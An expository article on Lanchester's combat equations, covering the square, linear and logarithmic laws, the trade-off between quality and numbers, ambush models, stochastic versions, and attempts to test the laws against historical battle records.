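A small force of good units does better under the linear law, and a large force of weaker ones under the square law, so each commander has a reason to try to choose the conditions of the fight. In MacKay's example, 200 Reds beat 100 Greens in the open, even though each Green is three times as effective as a Red. If the Greens can hold a passage where units must fight one-on-one, Red's fighting strength is 200 and Green's is 300, and Green wins with 33 units left.

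Lanchester quoted Macaulay's lines about a narrow path where three men may stop a thousand, and said that they belonged to the past, because ten thousand modern weapons can be aimed at one man. A passage therefore has to block the enemy's fire as well as his movement. Even with swords, three men could destroy a thousand equally determined opponents only if each was worth more than 333 of them. The passage gives them time, since only three opponents can fight at once. In Macaulay's poem, Horatius and his two companions only have to hold up the Etruscan army until the Romans behind them have cut down the bridge.

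A commander can counter area fire by spreading his units out. Lanchester advised cavalry caught in the open by aircraft to disperse over the widest possible front or get into the woods. By the formula for area fire, 100 units spread over four square kilometres are as strong as 400 on one square kilometre, if they shoot as well from their new positions. Dispersal gives no such protection against an enemy who can see and aim at each unit.

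A larger force can respond by closing in, as Lanchester's riflemen did, or by getting better at finding targets. Giant Battling Robots cites the US military's battlefield information systems, which show commanders where the enemy is. A shooter who knows where the next target is loses little time searching, even when few targets are left, so better information can restore the square law without changing the weapons.

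Hiding works best when it stops the enemy from aiming but lets one's own units aim, so that each side fights under a different law. MacKay suggests placing tanks or guns just inside the edge of a wood, well dispersed and disguised, where the enemy can only fire blindly at them. If the enemy later locates them, it can attack the scattered groups one at a time, so MacKay adds that such a force must be able to regroup quickly.

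## How much quality makes up for fewer units

Lanchester judged whether two unequal forces were evenly matched by comparing the percentage of men each lost. In his example, 500 men with magazine rifles fight 1,000 men with single-shot rifles. If the smaller force loses 100 men while the larger loses 200, each has lost a fifth of its men, so the odds are still two to one and neither side is winning. Half as many men have inflicted twice the losses, so each is four times as effective as one of his opponents.

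The same reasoning works at any odds. Suppose Red has k times as many units as Green. Green keeps pace if it puts k Reds out of action for every unit of its own that it loses. Under aimed fire it has to do this with 1/k as many shooters, so each Green must be k × k times as effective as a Red. In duels, and under area fire if both forces cover equal ground, being k times as effective is enough. Setting the two fighting strengths equal gives the same rule. The quality ratio that Green needs is

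g/r = (R₀/G₀)² = k² under the square law, and

g/r = R₀/G₀ = k under the linear law.

| Odds against the smaller force | Quality ratio needed, square law | Quality ratio needed, linear law |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 to 1 | 9 | 3 |
| 10 to 1 | 100 | 10 |
| 100 to 1 | 10,000 | 100 |

The two columns differ by a factor of k, so a planner who assumes the wrong law misjudges the required quality by a factor of two at odds of two to one, and by a factor of a hundred at a hundred to one. Even at modest odds, the choice of law can change the predicted winner. In *Fight the power*, a paper on fighting in human evolution, Johnson and MacKay (2015) compare a side whose members are 30 per cent better with one that has 20 per cent more members. The better fighters win under the linear law, since 1.3 is more than 1.2, but lose under the square law, since 1.3 is less than 1.2², which is 1.44.

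Under the square law, the number of ordinary units that one better unit can replace is the square root of the quality ratio. Lanchester's machine-gunner does the work of sixteen riflemen and so can replace four of them, which means 250 gunners match 1,000 riflemen. At Osipov's rate of fire, the riflemen hit 40 gunners in the first interval and the gunners hit 160 riflemen, which is 16 per cent of each force. If both sides can only fire into an area, 63 gunners are enough to match the 1,000 riflemen, but in an aimed fight they match only about 250.

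The quality ratio can change during a fight. Taylor and Brown, in *Numerical Determination of the Parity-Condition Parameter for Lanchester-Type Equations of Modern Warfare*, consider an attack at constant speed on a fixed position, in which both sides' fire becomes more effective as the range closes. For example, two weapons might be equally effective at point-blank range and useless beyond 2,000 metres. If one loses effectiveness linearly with distance, it keeps half at 1,000 metres. If the other's effectiveness falls along a steeper curve, it may keep only a quarter, which makes the quality ratio at that distance two. When both sides' effectiveness changes in the same proportion, the square law still holds. Otherwise there is still a break-even number, but finding it requires knowing how each side's effectiveness changes throughout the approach.

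The quality ratio a force needs also depends on the odds in each fight, which may be very different from those between the two armies. Albanese (1986) discussed this in *Can "High Tech" Subordinate Numerical Superiority?*, written at the US Air Force's School of Aerospace Medicine with the Soviet army in mind. Suppose that a Blue force of 1,000 faces 2,000 Reds and has a quality ratio of six, more than the four it needs in a pitched battle. But if 200 Reds ambush 20 Blues, the local odds are ten to one and the Blues would need a quality ratio of 100. All 20 Blues die, and Red loses about six men. After fifty such ambushes Blue has nobody left and Red has lost only 15 per cent of its force.

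### Firepower and survival

"Quality" combines two different things. One unit's effectiveness depends on how often it hits and on how many hits its target can take. If Green units hit twice as often, g doubles. If they can take twice as many hits, r halves, because each Red needs twice as long to put one out of action. Either change doubles the quality ratio g/r, which is therefore

(Green's firepower × Green's survival) / (Red's firepower × Red's survival).

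Survival here means how long a unit lasts under a given weight of fire, whether because of armour, speed or a small outline. Chase's 1902 formula had the same structure, with "destruction" and "life" as the two factors.

"Twice as good" can mean twice the firepower, which doubles the quality ratio, or twice as good in both respects, which quadruples it. The table shows how many ordinary units 100 improved ones can match in each case.

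| Improvement | Quality ratio | Ordinary units matched, square law | Ordinary units matched, linear law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice the firepower | 2 | 141 | 200 |
| Twice the survival | 2 | 141 | 200 |
| Twice both | 4 | 200 | 400 |
| Ten times both | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

Under the square law, units with twice the enemy's firepower and twice its survivability are worth exactly twice their number. A force outnumbered k to one needs a k² advantage in quality, so at ten to one it needs a hundredfold advantage, which it can reach with ten times the firepower and ten times the survivability. Under the linear law, units that are twice as good in both respects are worth four times their number. A swordsman who strikes twice as often and can take twice as many blows is an even match for four ordinary opponents if they come at him one at a time.

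Defensive positions improve both factors at once. Cover makes the defenders harder to hit, and terrain that forces the attackers into narrow approaches makes the attackers easier to hit. An old rule of thumb is that an attacker needs three times the defender's force to break even against prepared positions on good ground. Davis (1995), in the RAND study *Aggregation, Disaggregation, and the 3:1 Rule in Ground Combat*, points out that this means a quality ratio of nine under the square law. The two effects together produce that ratio if each is worth a factor of three. Davis also found that the advantage shrinks on a larger scale. Where the rule holds in each sector of a long front, the attacker may need only about one and a half times the defender's total force, because he can choose which sectors to concentrate in.

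Measuring the two factors is harder than multiplying them. Lanchester suggested rating a battleship by the weight of shot it could fire per minute, or by the energy of that shot, which he called the ship's horse-power as a fighting machine. Both figures measure only firepower, so he restricted the comparison to ships with similar guns and about the same weight of armour. He added that which of two ships is stronger may depend on the range. Multiplying the factors also fails in some cases. A heavier bullet puts no more men out of action if every hit from a lighter one already disables a man, and if armour stops every bullet, rifle fire is useless however many riflemen there are.

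### What counts as a unit

Anyone who applies a law about numbers has to decide what to count, and it may seem that one could change the result by counting squads instead of soldiers. MacKay shows that this makes no difference. Take Osipov's 1,000 riflemen against 800, and group the 1,000 into 100 squads of ten. Each squad hits 0.4 enemies per interval instead of 0.04. On the other side, a rifleman who hits 0.04 men per interval destroys only 0.004 of a squad. The two fighting strengths, before and after the regrouping, are:

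| | Larger side | Smaller side |
|---|---|---|
| Counting soldiers | 0.04 × 1,000² = 40,000 | 0.04 × 800² = 25,600 |
| Counting squads on the larger side | 0.4 × 100² = 4,000 | 0.004 × 800² = 2,560 |

Both figures fall to a tenth, so the comparison doesn't change. A squad has ten times the firepower of a single enemy and takes ten times as long to destroy, so its quality ratio is 100. This also shows why k² appears in the break-even rule, because a unit k times as good in both respects is equivalent to k ordinary units that move together.

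The equivalence fails if the group is more than the sum of its members. Men who fight back to back with swords protect each other, so killing ten of them takes more than ten times as long as killing one man fighting alone. Ten men in an armoured carrier are safer from rifles, but MacKay notes that they are now in a different battle, between armoured vehicles, where heavier weapons can kill all ten at once.

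Most forces contain units of different quality. Suppose a force has 100 machine-gunners with effectiveness 16 and 300 riflemen with effectiveness 1. MacKay proves that if the enemy's fire falls on everyone alike, the force fights as though all 400 had the average effectiveness, which is (100 × 16 + 300 × 1)/400 = 4.75. Both groups shrink at the same percentage rate, so this average stays the same throughout the battle. The force's fighting strength is 4.75 × 400² = 760,000, equal to that of about 870 riflemen.

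Lanchester had a different rule for mixed forces. He took the square root of each unit's strength, added the roots and squared the total. This counts each gunner as four riflemen, so the force is worth only 700 riflemen. MacKay, citing the political scientist John Lepingwell, calls this a mistake, and it is one if gunners are no harder to kill than riflemen. The 300 riflemen draw three-quarters of the fire, so the gunners survive much longer than they would in a force of their own, and Lanchester's rule does not account for this. But he had in mind a fleet of unequal ships, for which the rule can be right. If a large ship has four times the guns of a small one, takes four times as many hits to sink and attracts four times the fire, it is equivalent to four small ships, and adding the square roots gives the correct total.

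In practice an enemy would rather shoot the gunners first. The equations can also model this by treating the battle as two stages, with one group taking all the fire until it is gone. The fighting value of the same 400 men depends heavily on which group the enemy targets first.

| How the enemy's fire falls | Number of riflemen the mixed force matches |
|---|---|
| On the gunners first | 557 |
| On everyone alike | 872 |
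| On the riflemen first | 1,100 |

If the two groups fight one after the other, they match only 500. Good units are therefore worth far more behind a screen of ordinary ones than alone, provided the enemy cannot tell the two apart or cannot reach the good ones.

A common shortcut for mixed forces is to multiply each unit by a score for its "fighting power", add up the scores and square the total. In MacKay's example, an instructor counts 1,000 soldiers and 20 tanks, gives each tank a score of 30, and arrives at 1,600 units. Thomas Homer-Dixon and Lepingwell both wrote about such misuses of the square law in 1987. Davis cites them when he warns that scores can lead to contradictions, because Lanchester meant his variables to be counts of people or machines. In the machine-gun example, the 250 gunners and 1,000 riflemen are evenly matched. If each gunner gets a score of 16, the gunners become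 4,000 units and appear sixteen times as strong as the riflemen after squaring, because squaring the total counts quality twice when it should be counted once.

For the tanks, the size of the error depends on what the score of 30 measures. If a tank destroys thirty times as many enemies as a soldier but is just as easy to destroy, the correct strength is the average effectiveness (1.57) times 1,020², or about 1.63 million. The instructor's method gives 1,600² = 2.56 million, which is 57 per cent too high. If instead the tank has thirty times the firepower, takes thirty times as much fire to destroy and also draws thirty times as much fire, it is equivalent to thirty soldiers, and 1,600 is the right number. A score therefore has to come with an explanation of how it was calculated. Davis thinks it cleaner to leave the counts alone and put all differences in quality into the effectiveness of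 each unit.

### What a better unit may cost

A government with a fixed budget can buy only 1/c as many units if each costs c times as much. The break-even rule then applies with c in place of k, so the expensive unit must be c² times as effective under the square law and c times as effective under the linear law. If a force can buy either 100 ordinary units or 50 units with double the firepower at double the price, the 50 have half the fighting strength of the 100 under the square law (2 × 50² = 5,000 against 10,000). Under the linear law, the two purchases are equally good. Doubling both firepower and survival at double the price breaks even under the square law, because it makes each unit four times as effective.

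Albanese was pessimistic about expensive weapons because he assumed that price rises in proportion to effectiveness. Under the square law, 100 units that are each four times as effective match 200 ordinary ones, but on his assumption they cost twice as much in total. He doubted that the assumption would hold exactly, since an advanced country may pay higher wages but can also automate its factories. Under the square law, more effective units are the better buy as long as their price rises more slowly than the square root of their effectiveness.

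Some improvement in weapons is worthwhile because part of a unit's price usually has nothing to do with them. If a vehicle and its crew cost 80 and its gun costs 20, doubling the gun's firepower for another 20 raises the total price by a fifth. Under the square law, quality then needs to rise only by a factor of 1.44 to break even, so doubling it is a gain. If the vehicle and the gun each cost 50, doubling the firepower for another 50 raises the price by half. The break-even factor is then 2.25, so doubling is not enough. If firepower rises in proportion to spending on the gun, the best choice under the square law is to spend as much on the gun as on everything else. Under the linear law, spending more on the gun is always worthwhile because the loss of numbers matters less.

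MacKay finds the same half-and-half division for people. An army can move soldiers out of the fighting line to supply and direct the rest, making the remaining fighters more effective. If their effectiveness rises in proportion to the number of supporters per fighter, fighting strength is greatest when half the army is in support. If 10 per cent more supporters per fighter adds only about 5 per cent to effectiveness, the best share in support is a quarter. Under the linear law that share would be half, because thinning the line reduces fighting strength less.

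The people and money a unit requires are easy to understate when the unit is a machine. Lanchester compared one aeroplane with one cavalryman to work out how many aircraft an army should have. In his preface, Henderson called this "no sound basis for calculation", because a single aeroplane needed about twelve officers and men and cost more than twenty horses.

The comparison between numbers and quality changes if one counts lives as well as money. Johnson and MacKay calculate that when a side outnumbers equally good opponents by k to 1 and fights them to the finish, each of its soldiers has a 1 in k chance of dying under the linear law and roughly a 1 in 2k² chance under the square law. Albanese argued from similar formulas that larger numbers can protect soldiers as well as better weapons can, so a soldier might reasonably prefer a cheaper weapon and more comrades. This is right for the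 individual, but the larger force suffers more deaths in total. Against 100 ordinary enemies, a force of 200 ordinary soldiers and a force of 100 with fourfold quality both lose 13 per cent of their men under the square law, which is 27 deaths in the larger force and 13 in the smaller. A government that wants to keep total deaths low therefore has a reason to pay for quality even where the fighting strengths are equal.

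### Chance in small fights

The square law assumes forces large enough for luck to average out. To study smaller forces, mathematicians use a random version called the OK Corral model, after the 1881 gunfight in Tombstone, Arizona. Kuba and Panholzer (2011), in *On death processes and urn models*, describe it as a series of single shots. At each step, a gunman chosen at random from all those still standing kills one member of the other group, until one group is gone.

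Kearney and Martin (2019), in *On a stochastic version of Lanchester's model of combat*, give exact results for a version in which the sides can differ in quality. The chance that a side scores the next kill is its share of the total effectiveness on the field. Take two ordinary units against one of fourfold effectiveness, which the square law makes an even match. The pair has a combined effectiveness of 2 and the single unit has 4, so the pair wins at once with probability 2/6. Otherwise it loses a member, and the survivor has a chance of 1 in 5. The total is

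1/3 + (2/3 × 1/5) = 7/15,

so the pair wins 7 times in 15, or 47 per cent of the time. The rule does well for such a tiny fight. If the two have to come forward one at a time, as in a narrow passage, the better unit must win two duels in each of which its chance is 4/5. It does so 64 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent in the open.

The source of the quality also matters a little at this scale. Suppose the single unit's fourfold quality comes from double firepower and armour that always stops the first hit. The pair then wins only 7 times in 18, because the single unit fires at its full rate until the second hit disables it. In a large force such differences mostly average out.

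As forces grow, the side with more fighting strength becomes more likely to win. The next table gives the chance that ordinary units beat half as many better ones in the same random model. The square law predicts that the ordinary units win if the quality ratio is 3, draw if it is 4 and lose if it is 5.

| Ordinary units against better ones | Quality ratio 3 | Quality ratio 4 | Quality ratio 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
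| 2 against 1 | 55% | 47% | 40% |
| 20 against 10 | 73% | 48% | 29% |
| 200 against 100 | 98% | 49% | 6% |

Whether the quality ratio is 3 or 5 makes only a modest difference to the odds when two units fight one, but it almost completely determines who wins when 200 fight 100.

Kearney and Martin's approximation for large forces explains why. It compares the gap between the two fighting strengths with the typical size of the random swings:

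θ = ½(rR₀² − gG₀²) / √(⅓(r²R₀³ + g²G₀³)).

Red's chance of winning is roughly the share of a bell curve that lies below θ, measured in standard deviations from the middle. If both forces become ten times as large, the gap grows a hundredfold but the random swings grow only about 32-fold, so θ roughly triples. With 12 units against 10 equally good ones, θ is 0.73 and the larger side wins 77 per cent of the time; with 120 against 100, θ is 2.3 and it wins about 99 per cent.

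Chance also decides evenly matched fights, which never end in Lanchester's equations. When two equally good forces of 100 fight, the winner has about 33 units left on average, or a third of its force. The number of survivors grows in proportion to the forces' initial size raised to the power ¾, so when two forces of 10,000 fight, the winner has about 1,050 units left, or roughly a tenth.

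## Combat that fits neither law

A side's losses may depend on both sides' numbers in a way that matches neither the square law nor the linear law. In a 1995 study of the Ardennes campaign, the analyst Jerome Bracken used a pair of equations that contains both laws as special cases. MacKay gives them as

dR/dt = −g R^q G^p and dG/dt = −r G^q R^p,

where R^q means R to the power q. (In the equations for area fire, the letters p and q stood for areas. Here they are powers.) The power p determines how steeply a side's losses rise with the enemy's numbers, and q how steeply they rise with its own. If p is 1 and q is 0.5, a force loses units twice as fast when it faces twice as many enemies, and also when it has four times as many units of its own.

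Dividing the second equation by the first, as for the square law, leaves

g G^(p−q) dG = r R^(p−q) dR.

Adding up the small losses raises each power by one, which gives

rR^α − gG^α = constant, with α = 1 + p − q,

as long as α is above zero. Alpha is the numbers exponent, the power to which numbers are raised in fighting strength. Extra units increase the enemy's losses, so p adds to the exponent, but they may also increase their own side's losses, so q reduces it. Under aimed fire p is 1 and q is 0, and α is 2. Under area fire both are 1, and in duels both are 0, so α is 1 in either case. (MacKay's note prints 0 for area fire, which is a slip.)

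Doubling a force's numbers is worth multiplying its quality by 2^α, and a force outnumbered k to one needs a quality ratio of k^α.

| Numbers exponent | Doubling numbers is worth | Quality ratio needed at ten to one |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 times the quality | 100 |
| 1.5 | 2.8 times | 32 |
| 1 | 2 times | 10 |
| 0.7 | 1.6 times | 5 |

Osipov considered an exponent of 1.5, and the values of p and q that the analyst Dean Hartley fitted to a range of battles give an exponent of 0.7. An exponent below 1 implies that a force is stronger when it meets the enemy in parts, one after another. If the force is divided into N equal parts, its fighting strength is N^(1−α) times what it would be in one body, where α is the exponent. Splitting the force in two halves its strength at an exponent of 2, but adds 23 per cent at 0.7. Few commanders would believe that, so a fitted exponent this low may partly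 reflect something other than numbers, such as large armies having fought on worse ground.

MacKay calls giving up clear assumptions and fitting the exponents to data instead "always a dangerous path." The square law comes with a description of how the men fight, so one can check whether a given battle matches it, but an exponent of 0.7 comes with no description to check.

### Soldiers who see only part of the field

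Limited vision can produce a result between the two laws. *Dispersed combat as mass action with finite search* (Pincombe, Pincombe and Pearce, 2016) assumes that each soldier notices enemies only within a certain area around him and shoots whenever that area contains any. Suppose the area is 1 per cent of the battlefield and the enemies are scattered at random. With 500 enemies, 99 per cent of the soldiers have a target. With 100 enemies, 63 per cent do, and with 10, only about 10 per cent do.

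On a crowded field, a few more enemies don't change the number of soldiers shooting, so the square law holds. On a nearly empty field, each extra enemy gives a target to a soldier who had none, which produces the linear law. Between these extremes, the exponent changes as the fight goes on. By these equations, a force that grows from 100 to 200 units, against enemies who each see 1 per cent of the field, becomes about 2.5 times as strong, compared with 4 times under the square law and twice under the linear law.

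Pincombe and colleagues calculate that, with 100 soldiers on each side, the square law is accurate to within about 1 per cent at the start of the battle if each soldier can see just under 5 per cent of the field. In larger armies on the same field, each soldier needs to see a smaller share of it for the same accuracy. But if the field grows with the armies, so that troop density stays the same, combat still departs from the square law however large the armies are.

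### The logarithmic law

In the logarithmic law, a force's losses depend only on its own size:

dR/dt = −gR and dG/dt = −rG.

Here g is the fraction of Red that is lost per unit of time, and r is the same for Green. In Bracken's form p is 0 and q is 1, so α is 0 and the general formula no longer works. Dividing one equation by the other leaves g dG/G = r dR/R, and adding up these fractions gives logarithms, hence the name:

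r ln R − g ln G = constant.

Doubling a force's numbers does not make up for any disadvantage in quality, since 2^0 is 1. Suppose that 1,000 Greens lose 4 per cent of their force per interval and 100 Reds lose 2 per cent. After 35 intervals, about a quarter of the Greens and half of the Reds are left. If both sides give up after losing the same fraction, Green gives up first, and would do so even with 10,000 men. But after 35 intervals Green still has about 250 men to Red's 50, and the two forces are not equal in size until after 115 intervals, when each has ten men. Whether numbers matter under this law therefore depends on what ends the fight.

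Pincombe and colleagues trace the law to the results of tank trials. The law makes sense if the enemy has more guns than it needs. When enough guns cover a road to deal with every tank that appears on it, doubling the number of tanks doubles the losses, while adding a few more guns makes little difference. Losses from accidents, illness and friendly fire also depend on a force's own size.

One-on-one fighting also makes the smaller side's losses proportional to its own size, as in the logarithmic law. If everyone who can find an opponent fights and the rest wait, the number of pairs equals the size of the smaller force. When 500 men meet 1,000 of equal quality and each fighter puts 0.04 opponents out of action per interval, both sides lose 20 men in the first interval. The larger side's losses are proportional to its enemy's size, as in the square law. But the exchange ratio never changes,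 so the fight as a whole obeys the linear law. Someone with only one side's casualty records could easily pick the wrong law.

### Ambushes

The best-known model in which the two sides fight under different laws is from S. J. Deitchman's 1962 paper, *A Lanchester Model of Guerrilla Warfare*. Deitchman meant it to explain how guerrillas can beat a regular army that has more men and better weapons. Dividing the army into small groups is not enough to explain this. If Red fights in groups of m, its fighting strength is r × m × R by the earlier formula for divided forces. If the regulars outnumber the guerrillas four to one overall and are twice as effective, the guerrillas would have to bring eight men for every regular to each open fight between small groups.

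An ambush greatly reduces the number they need. Let Red be the regulars, who are in full view, and Green the hidden guerrillas. The guerrillas use aimed fire, while the regulars can only shoot into the area where they think the guerrillas are. If one regular's fire puts a fraction s of the guerrillas out of action per unit of time, the loss rates are

dR/dt = −gG and dG/dt = −sRG.

Dividing the second by the first cancels G and leaves sR dR = g dG. Adding up the losses then gives

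sR² − 2gG = constant.

The two sides are evenly matched when R₀² = (2g/s)G₀.

Suppose that ten guerrillas lie in a thicket of 500 square metres, each exposing a tenth of a square metre. A bullet fired blindly into the thicket has a 1 in 5,000 chance of hitting any given guerrilla. A guerrilla's aimed shot hits one time in ten, and everybody fires at the same rate. Then g/s is 5,000/10 = 500, and R₀² is 2 × 500 × 10 = 10,000, so the ten guerrillas are a match for 100 regulars with the same rifles. To match them in an aimed fight in the open, each guerrilla would have to be 100 times as effective as a regular.

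If 50 regulars walk into this ambush, all of them die and seven or eight of the guerrillas survive. If 150 do, the regulars win but lose 38 men killing ten guerrillas. Slavík and Švígler point out that the regulars can be wiped out in a finite time, while the guerrillas only dwindle towards zero, because the last few are very hard to hit by chance.

Only the regulars' numbers are squared, so twenty guerrillas in the same thicket match 141 regulars, not 200. If the twenty spread out over a thicket twice the size, they match 200.

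The different exponents make it much worse for the regulars to divide their force. On average, a patrol of ten inflicts only a tenth of a casualty on the guerrillas. If the patrols arrive one at a time and the guerrillas can set up the same ambush again after each, wearing down the ten guerrillas takes about 100 patrols, or 1,000 regulars. The guerrillas lose no fighting strength by dividing if each group has as much cover as the whole force had. This is a serious problem for an army that has to guard many places at once. Deitchman concluded that the regulars could win with suitable weapons, countertactics and group sizes, but that it would be very hard to reduce the large overall numbers they had needed in recent successful campaigns.

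Information can make a large difference, however. Slavík and Švígler discuss a model by Kaplan, Kress and Szechtman in which the chance that a regular's shot is directed at a guerrilla depends on the army's intelligence as well as on how many guerrillas are left. In the thicket, a blind shot has a 1 in 500 chance of hitting anyone while all ten guerrillas remain. If just one shot in fifty is aimed, with a 1 in 10 chance of a hit, the regulars score about twice as many hits at the start. Their advantage grows as guerrillas are hit, because an aimed shot keeps its 1 in 10 chance even when only one guerrilla is left, while a blind shot is then a tenth as likely to hit anyone as it was at the start. The break-even number falls from 100 regulars to about 56. Differences in information between the two sides are a main subject of the work on irregular warfare that *Lanchester Models* (2020) reviews.

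Kisi and Hirose (1966), in *Winning Probability in an Ambush Engagement*, added chance to Deitchman's model. In a simple version, each side's chance of taking the next casualty is proportional to its loss rate. Both rates are proportional to G, so the probability that the next man hit is a regular is g/(g + sR), however many guerrillas there are. It is 5 in 6 when 100 regulars are left and rises as their number falls. The ten guerrillas beat the 100 regulars about 45 per cent of the time, so the break-even formula is a good guide even for such a small ambush.

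### A few strong units among plentiful targets

A small force may also do better than the square law predicts if the larger one cannot bring its numbers to bear. MacKay considers a case with a huge number of Reds and a few Greens who are far more effective. Early on, the Greens have targets everywhere, but most of the Reds have nothing to shoot at. He therefore assumes

dR/dt = −gG(R/R₀) and dG/dt = −rG.

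At the start each Green destroys g Reds per unit of time, and this rate falls as the Reds thin out. The Reds' total rate of success depends on the number of Greens and not on their own. Doubling the Reds would not kill the Greens any faster; it would only leave them with more Reds to destroy. The second equation gives G = G₀e^(−rt), a steady percentage decline. Putting this into the first gives

R = R₀ exp[−(gG₀/rR₀)(1 − e^(−rt))].

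When half the Greens are left, e^(−rt) is ½, and the Reds are down to R₀ exp(−½ gG₀/rR₀). If gG₀ is much larger than rR₀, so that Green would easily win under the linear law, few Reds remain by then. MacKay concludes that a technologically superior force among plentiful targets may be fighting a linear-law battle even when all the fire is aimed.

He adds in a footnote that Green may still lose in the end, because the equations describe only the early stage. Once the Reds can use their numbers, one has to switch to the ordinary equations for aimed fire. The table shows what happens to 100 Greens against 1,000 Reds if the switch comes when 50 Greens are left.

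| Quality ratio g/r | Reds left at the switch | Result of the aimed fight that follows |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 549 | Red wins with 521 left |
| 27 | 259 | About even |
| 50 | 82 | Green wins with 49 left |

With a quality ratio of 12, Green would win under the linear law, which requires only 10. Here it destroys almost half of the Reds before the switch but then loses badly. To break even, Green needs a ratio of about 27, well below the 100 it would need if the square law applied from the start. If the Reds organise sooner, when 80 Greens are left, the break-even ratio rises to about 36.

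MacKay's first equation arguably understates Green's effectiveness. If targets are plentiful, a gunner is limited by how fast he can fire, so his kill rate should not drop as soon as some of the Reds are gone. Without the factor R/R₀, the early stage has a constant exchange ratio and follows the linear law exactly. A quality ratio of 16 is then enough to break even if the switch comes at 50 Greens. Under either assumption, the main uncertainty is how long the Reds' numbers stay useless. The equations don't determine this, because it depends on the ground and on how well the Reds coordinate.

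### Extensions from 2025 and 2026

Researchers have continued to extend the equations. *The planar Lanchester model of insurgent warfare* (2025) lists versions for three-sided wars, for joint land and air operations, and for attacks that are part physical and part cyber. Other versions account for reinforcements. For ships that exchange missiles, analysts often use salvo models instead, in which losses come in pulses.

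Slavík and Švígler use a more general version of Bracken's form, taken from earlier work, in which each side has its own powers. The loss rates then contain four powers, but the winner and the number of survivors depend on only two combinations of them, a numbers exponent for each side. Red's exponent is 1, plus the power of R in Green's loss rate, minus the power of R in Red's own, and Green's is calculated the same way from the powers of G. In Deitchman's ambush this gives 2 for the regulars (1 + 1 − 0) and 1 for the guerrillas (1 + 1 − 1). Two fights with the same pair of exponents and the same effectiveness can therefore run at very different speeds and still end the same way. In their 2026 paper, which is purely mathematical, Slavík and Švígler prove that the all-or-nothing rule for inflicting the greatest losses across several battlefields works whenever both exponents are at least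 1.

*The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* adds chance to the square law by modelling the two forces as a pair of interacting particles jostled at random. It calculates the probability that 60 attackers beat 20 defenders. If both sides can bear equal losses, the chances are about even when each defender is nine times as effective as an attacker, as the square law predicts. If the attackers give up after losing 30 per cent of their force and the defenders only after losing 50 per cent, the break-even effectiveness ratio in the ordinary equations falls to 6.1. With chance included, the defenders can keep the advantage even below that ratio. These results come from numerical calculations, not battle data.

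*The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) did use battle data, covering both armies at Kursk in 1943 and the American force at Iwo Jima in 1945. It forecast each day's strength from the days before, using a principle from physics by which a system follows the path that minimises a certain total. For the Germans at Kursk, the average error was about 0.14 per cent of the force, compared with 1.1 to 3.0 per cent for the square law refitted in the same way. At Iwo Jima the two methods did about equally well when fitted to all the earlier days, but the new one did better when fitted to only the previous two or three.

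This is weak evidence about how much numbers matter, because the new model forecasts each army's strength from its own past strength, without using the size of the enemy. In its simplest form, it predicts that an army will lose the same percentage tomorrow as it lost today. That forecast can be good under either law, since the number of enemies seldom changes much overnight.

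## Tests against the records of human battles

The two laws predict different exchange ratios, so a record of both sides' losses can help decide between them. Dividing Red's loss rate by Green's under aimed fire gives

Red's losses / Green's losses = (g/r) × (G/R).

If Red doubles its numbers, it loses half as many units for each Green it destroys. Under the linear law the numbers drop out, and the exchange ratio is the same at any odds. In the general case the force ratio G/R appears to the power α − 1, where α is the numbers exponent. Taking logarithms turns this into a straight line:

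log(exchange ratio) = log(g/r) + (α − 1) × log(G/R).

Researchers can plot one point for each battle, or for each day of a battle, and measure the slope. The slope should be 1 under the square law, 0 under the linear law and −1 under the logarithmic law, in which a force's losses depend only on its own size.

The height of the line depends on the quality ratio, which is usually unknown, so the total losses in a single battle cannot show which law applies. After five intervals, Osipov's 1,000 riflemen have lost 141 men and their 800 opponents 185. The square law fits these totals if all the men are equally good, but the linear law fits them just as well if the larger side's men are 31 per cent better. Distinguishing the laws requires knowing the losses in each interval, because the exchange ratio falls from 0.80 to 0.72 under the square law but stays at 0.76 under the linear law.

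A test on a single battle therefore needs both sides' strengths and losses day by day, including reinforcements, with errors well below 10 per cent. Bracken (1995), in *Lanchester models of the Ardennes campaign*, notes that such two-sided records are very rare. Comparing many battles fought at different odds requires only totals for each battle, but the comparison is valid only if the quality ratio does not tend to change with the odds.

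### Osipov's 38 battles

Osipov compared 38 battles, from Austerlitz in 1805 to Mukden in 1905, leaving out attacks on fortresses and fighting against irregular troops. The larger army won 28 of them. It had fewer killed and wounded than its opponent in 21, more in 14 and the same number in three. Altogether the larger armies had 4,652,000 men and lost 603,000, while the smaller armies had 3,363,000 and lost 692,000.

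Osipov tried the square law and a version with the exponent 3/2 instead of 2, and found that 3/2 fitted better. To show why, the table treats his totals as one battle and gives the losses that each exponent predicts for the larger armies, given that the smaller ones lost 692,000.

| Numbers exponent | Predicted losses of the larger armies |
|---|---|
| 2 | 473,000 |
| 1.5 | 575,000 |
| 1 | 692,000 |
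| Actual losses | 603,000 |

Osipov thought the square law was roughly right for armies of up to 75,000 men, though even there an exponent of 3/2 was considerably closer. He gave ten possible reasons why the exponent fell short of 2. He had already admitted one weakness of the equations when he derived them. If one army's front is much wider than the other's, the men on its flanks have no enemy opposite them.

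His formula contains no term for quality, so the result depends heavily on his assumption that the larger and smaller armies were equally good on average. A straight line fitted to the 38 battles, with losses assumed equal when numbers are equal, has a slope of about 0.4, which means an exponent of 1.4. The standard error, a measure of how far chance might have shifted the result, is about 0.3. If the line can also move up or down, to allow for larger armies being better or worse than smaller ones, the slope becomes −0.1 with a standard error of 0.6, which is compatible with the square law, the linear law and the logarithmic law.

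The result is so uncertain because other factors affected losses far more than numbers did. At Königgrätz in 1866, 222,000 Prussians with breech-loading rifles lost 10,000 men, while 215,000 Austrians lost 43,000. At Wörth in 1870, 100,000 Germans attacked 45,000 French on high ground and lost twice as many men as the French. Osipov hoped that such differences would cancel out over many battles, but 38 battles are too few for that, and in most of them the odds were less than two to one.

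### Iwo Jima and the missing Japanese figures

According to Osipov's translators, nobody published a comparable test for another forty years. In 1954, J. H. Engel published "A Verification of Lanchester's Law", which applied the square law to the American landing on Iwo Jima in 1945. The battle looked suitable because the Japanese garrison could neither retreat nor receive reinforcements, and fought almost to the last man. Engel had daily figures for American strength, and the curve he calculated from the equations followed them closely.

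There was no such record for the Japanese, so the garrison's strength on each day had to come from the equations, from its estimated size at the landing to its destruction. American effectiveness follows from the requirement that the garrison be gone at the end, and Japanese effectiveness follows from the Americans' total losses. Only the shape of the American curve between its two ends is left to test. Nobody can calculate the exchange ratio for any particular day, so the comparison that best separates the laws is impossible.

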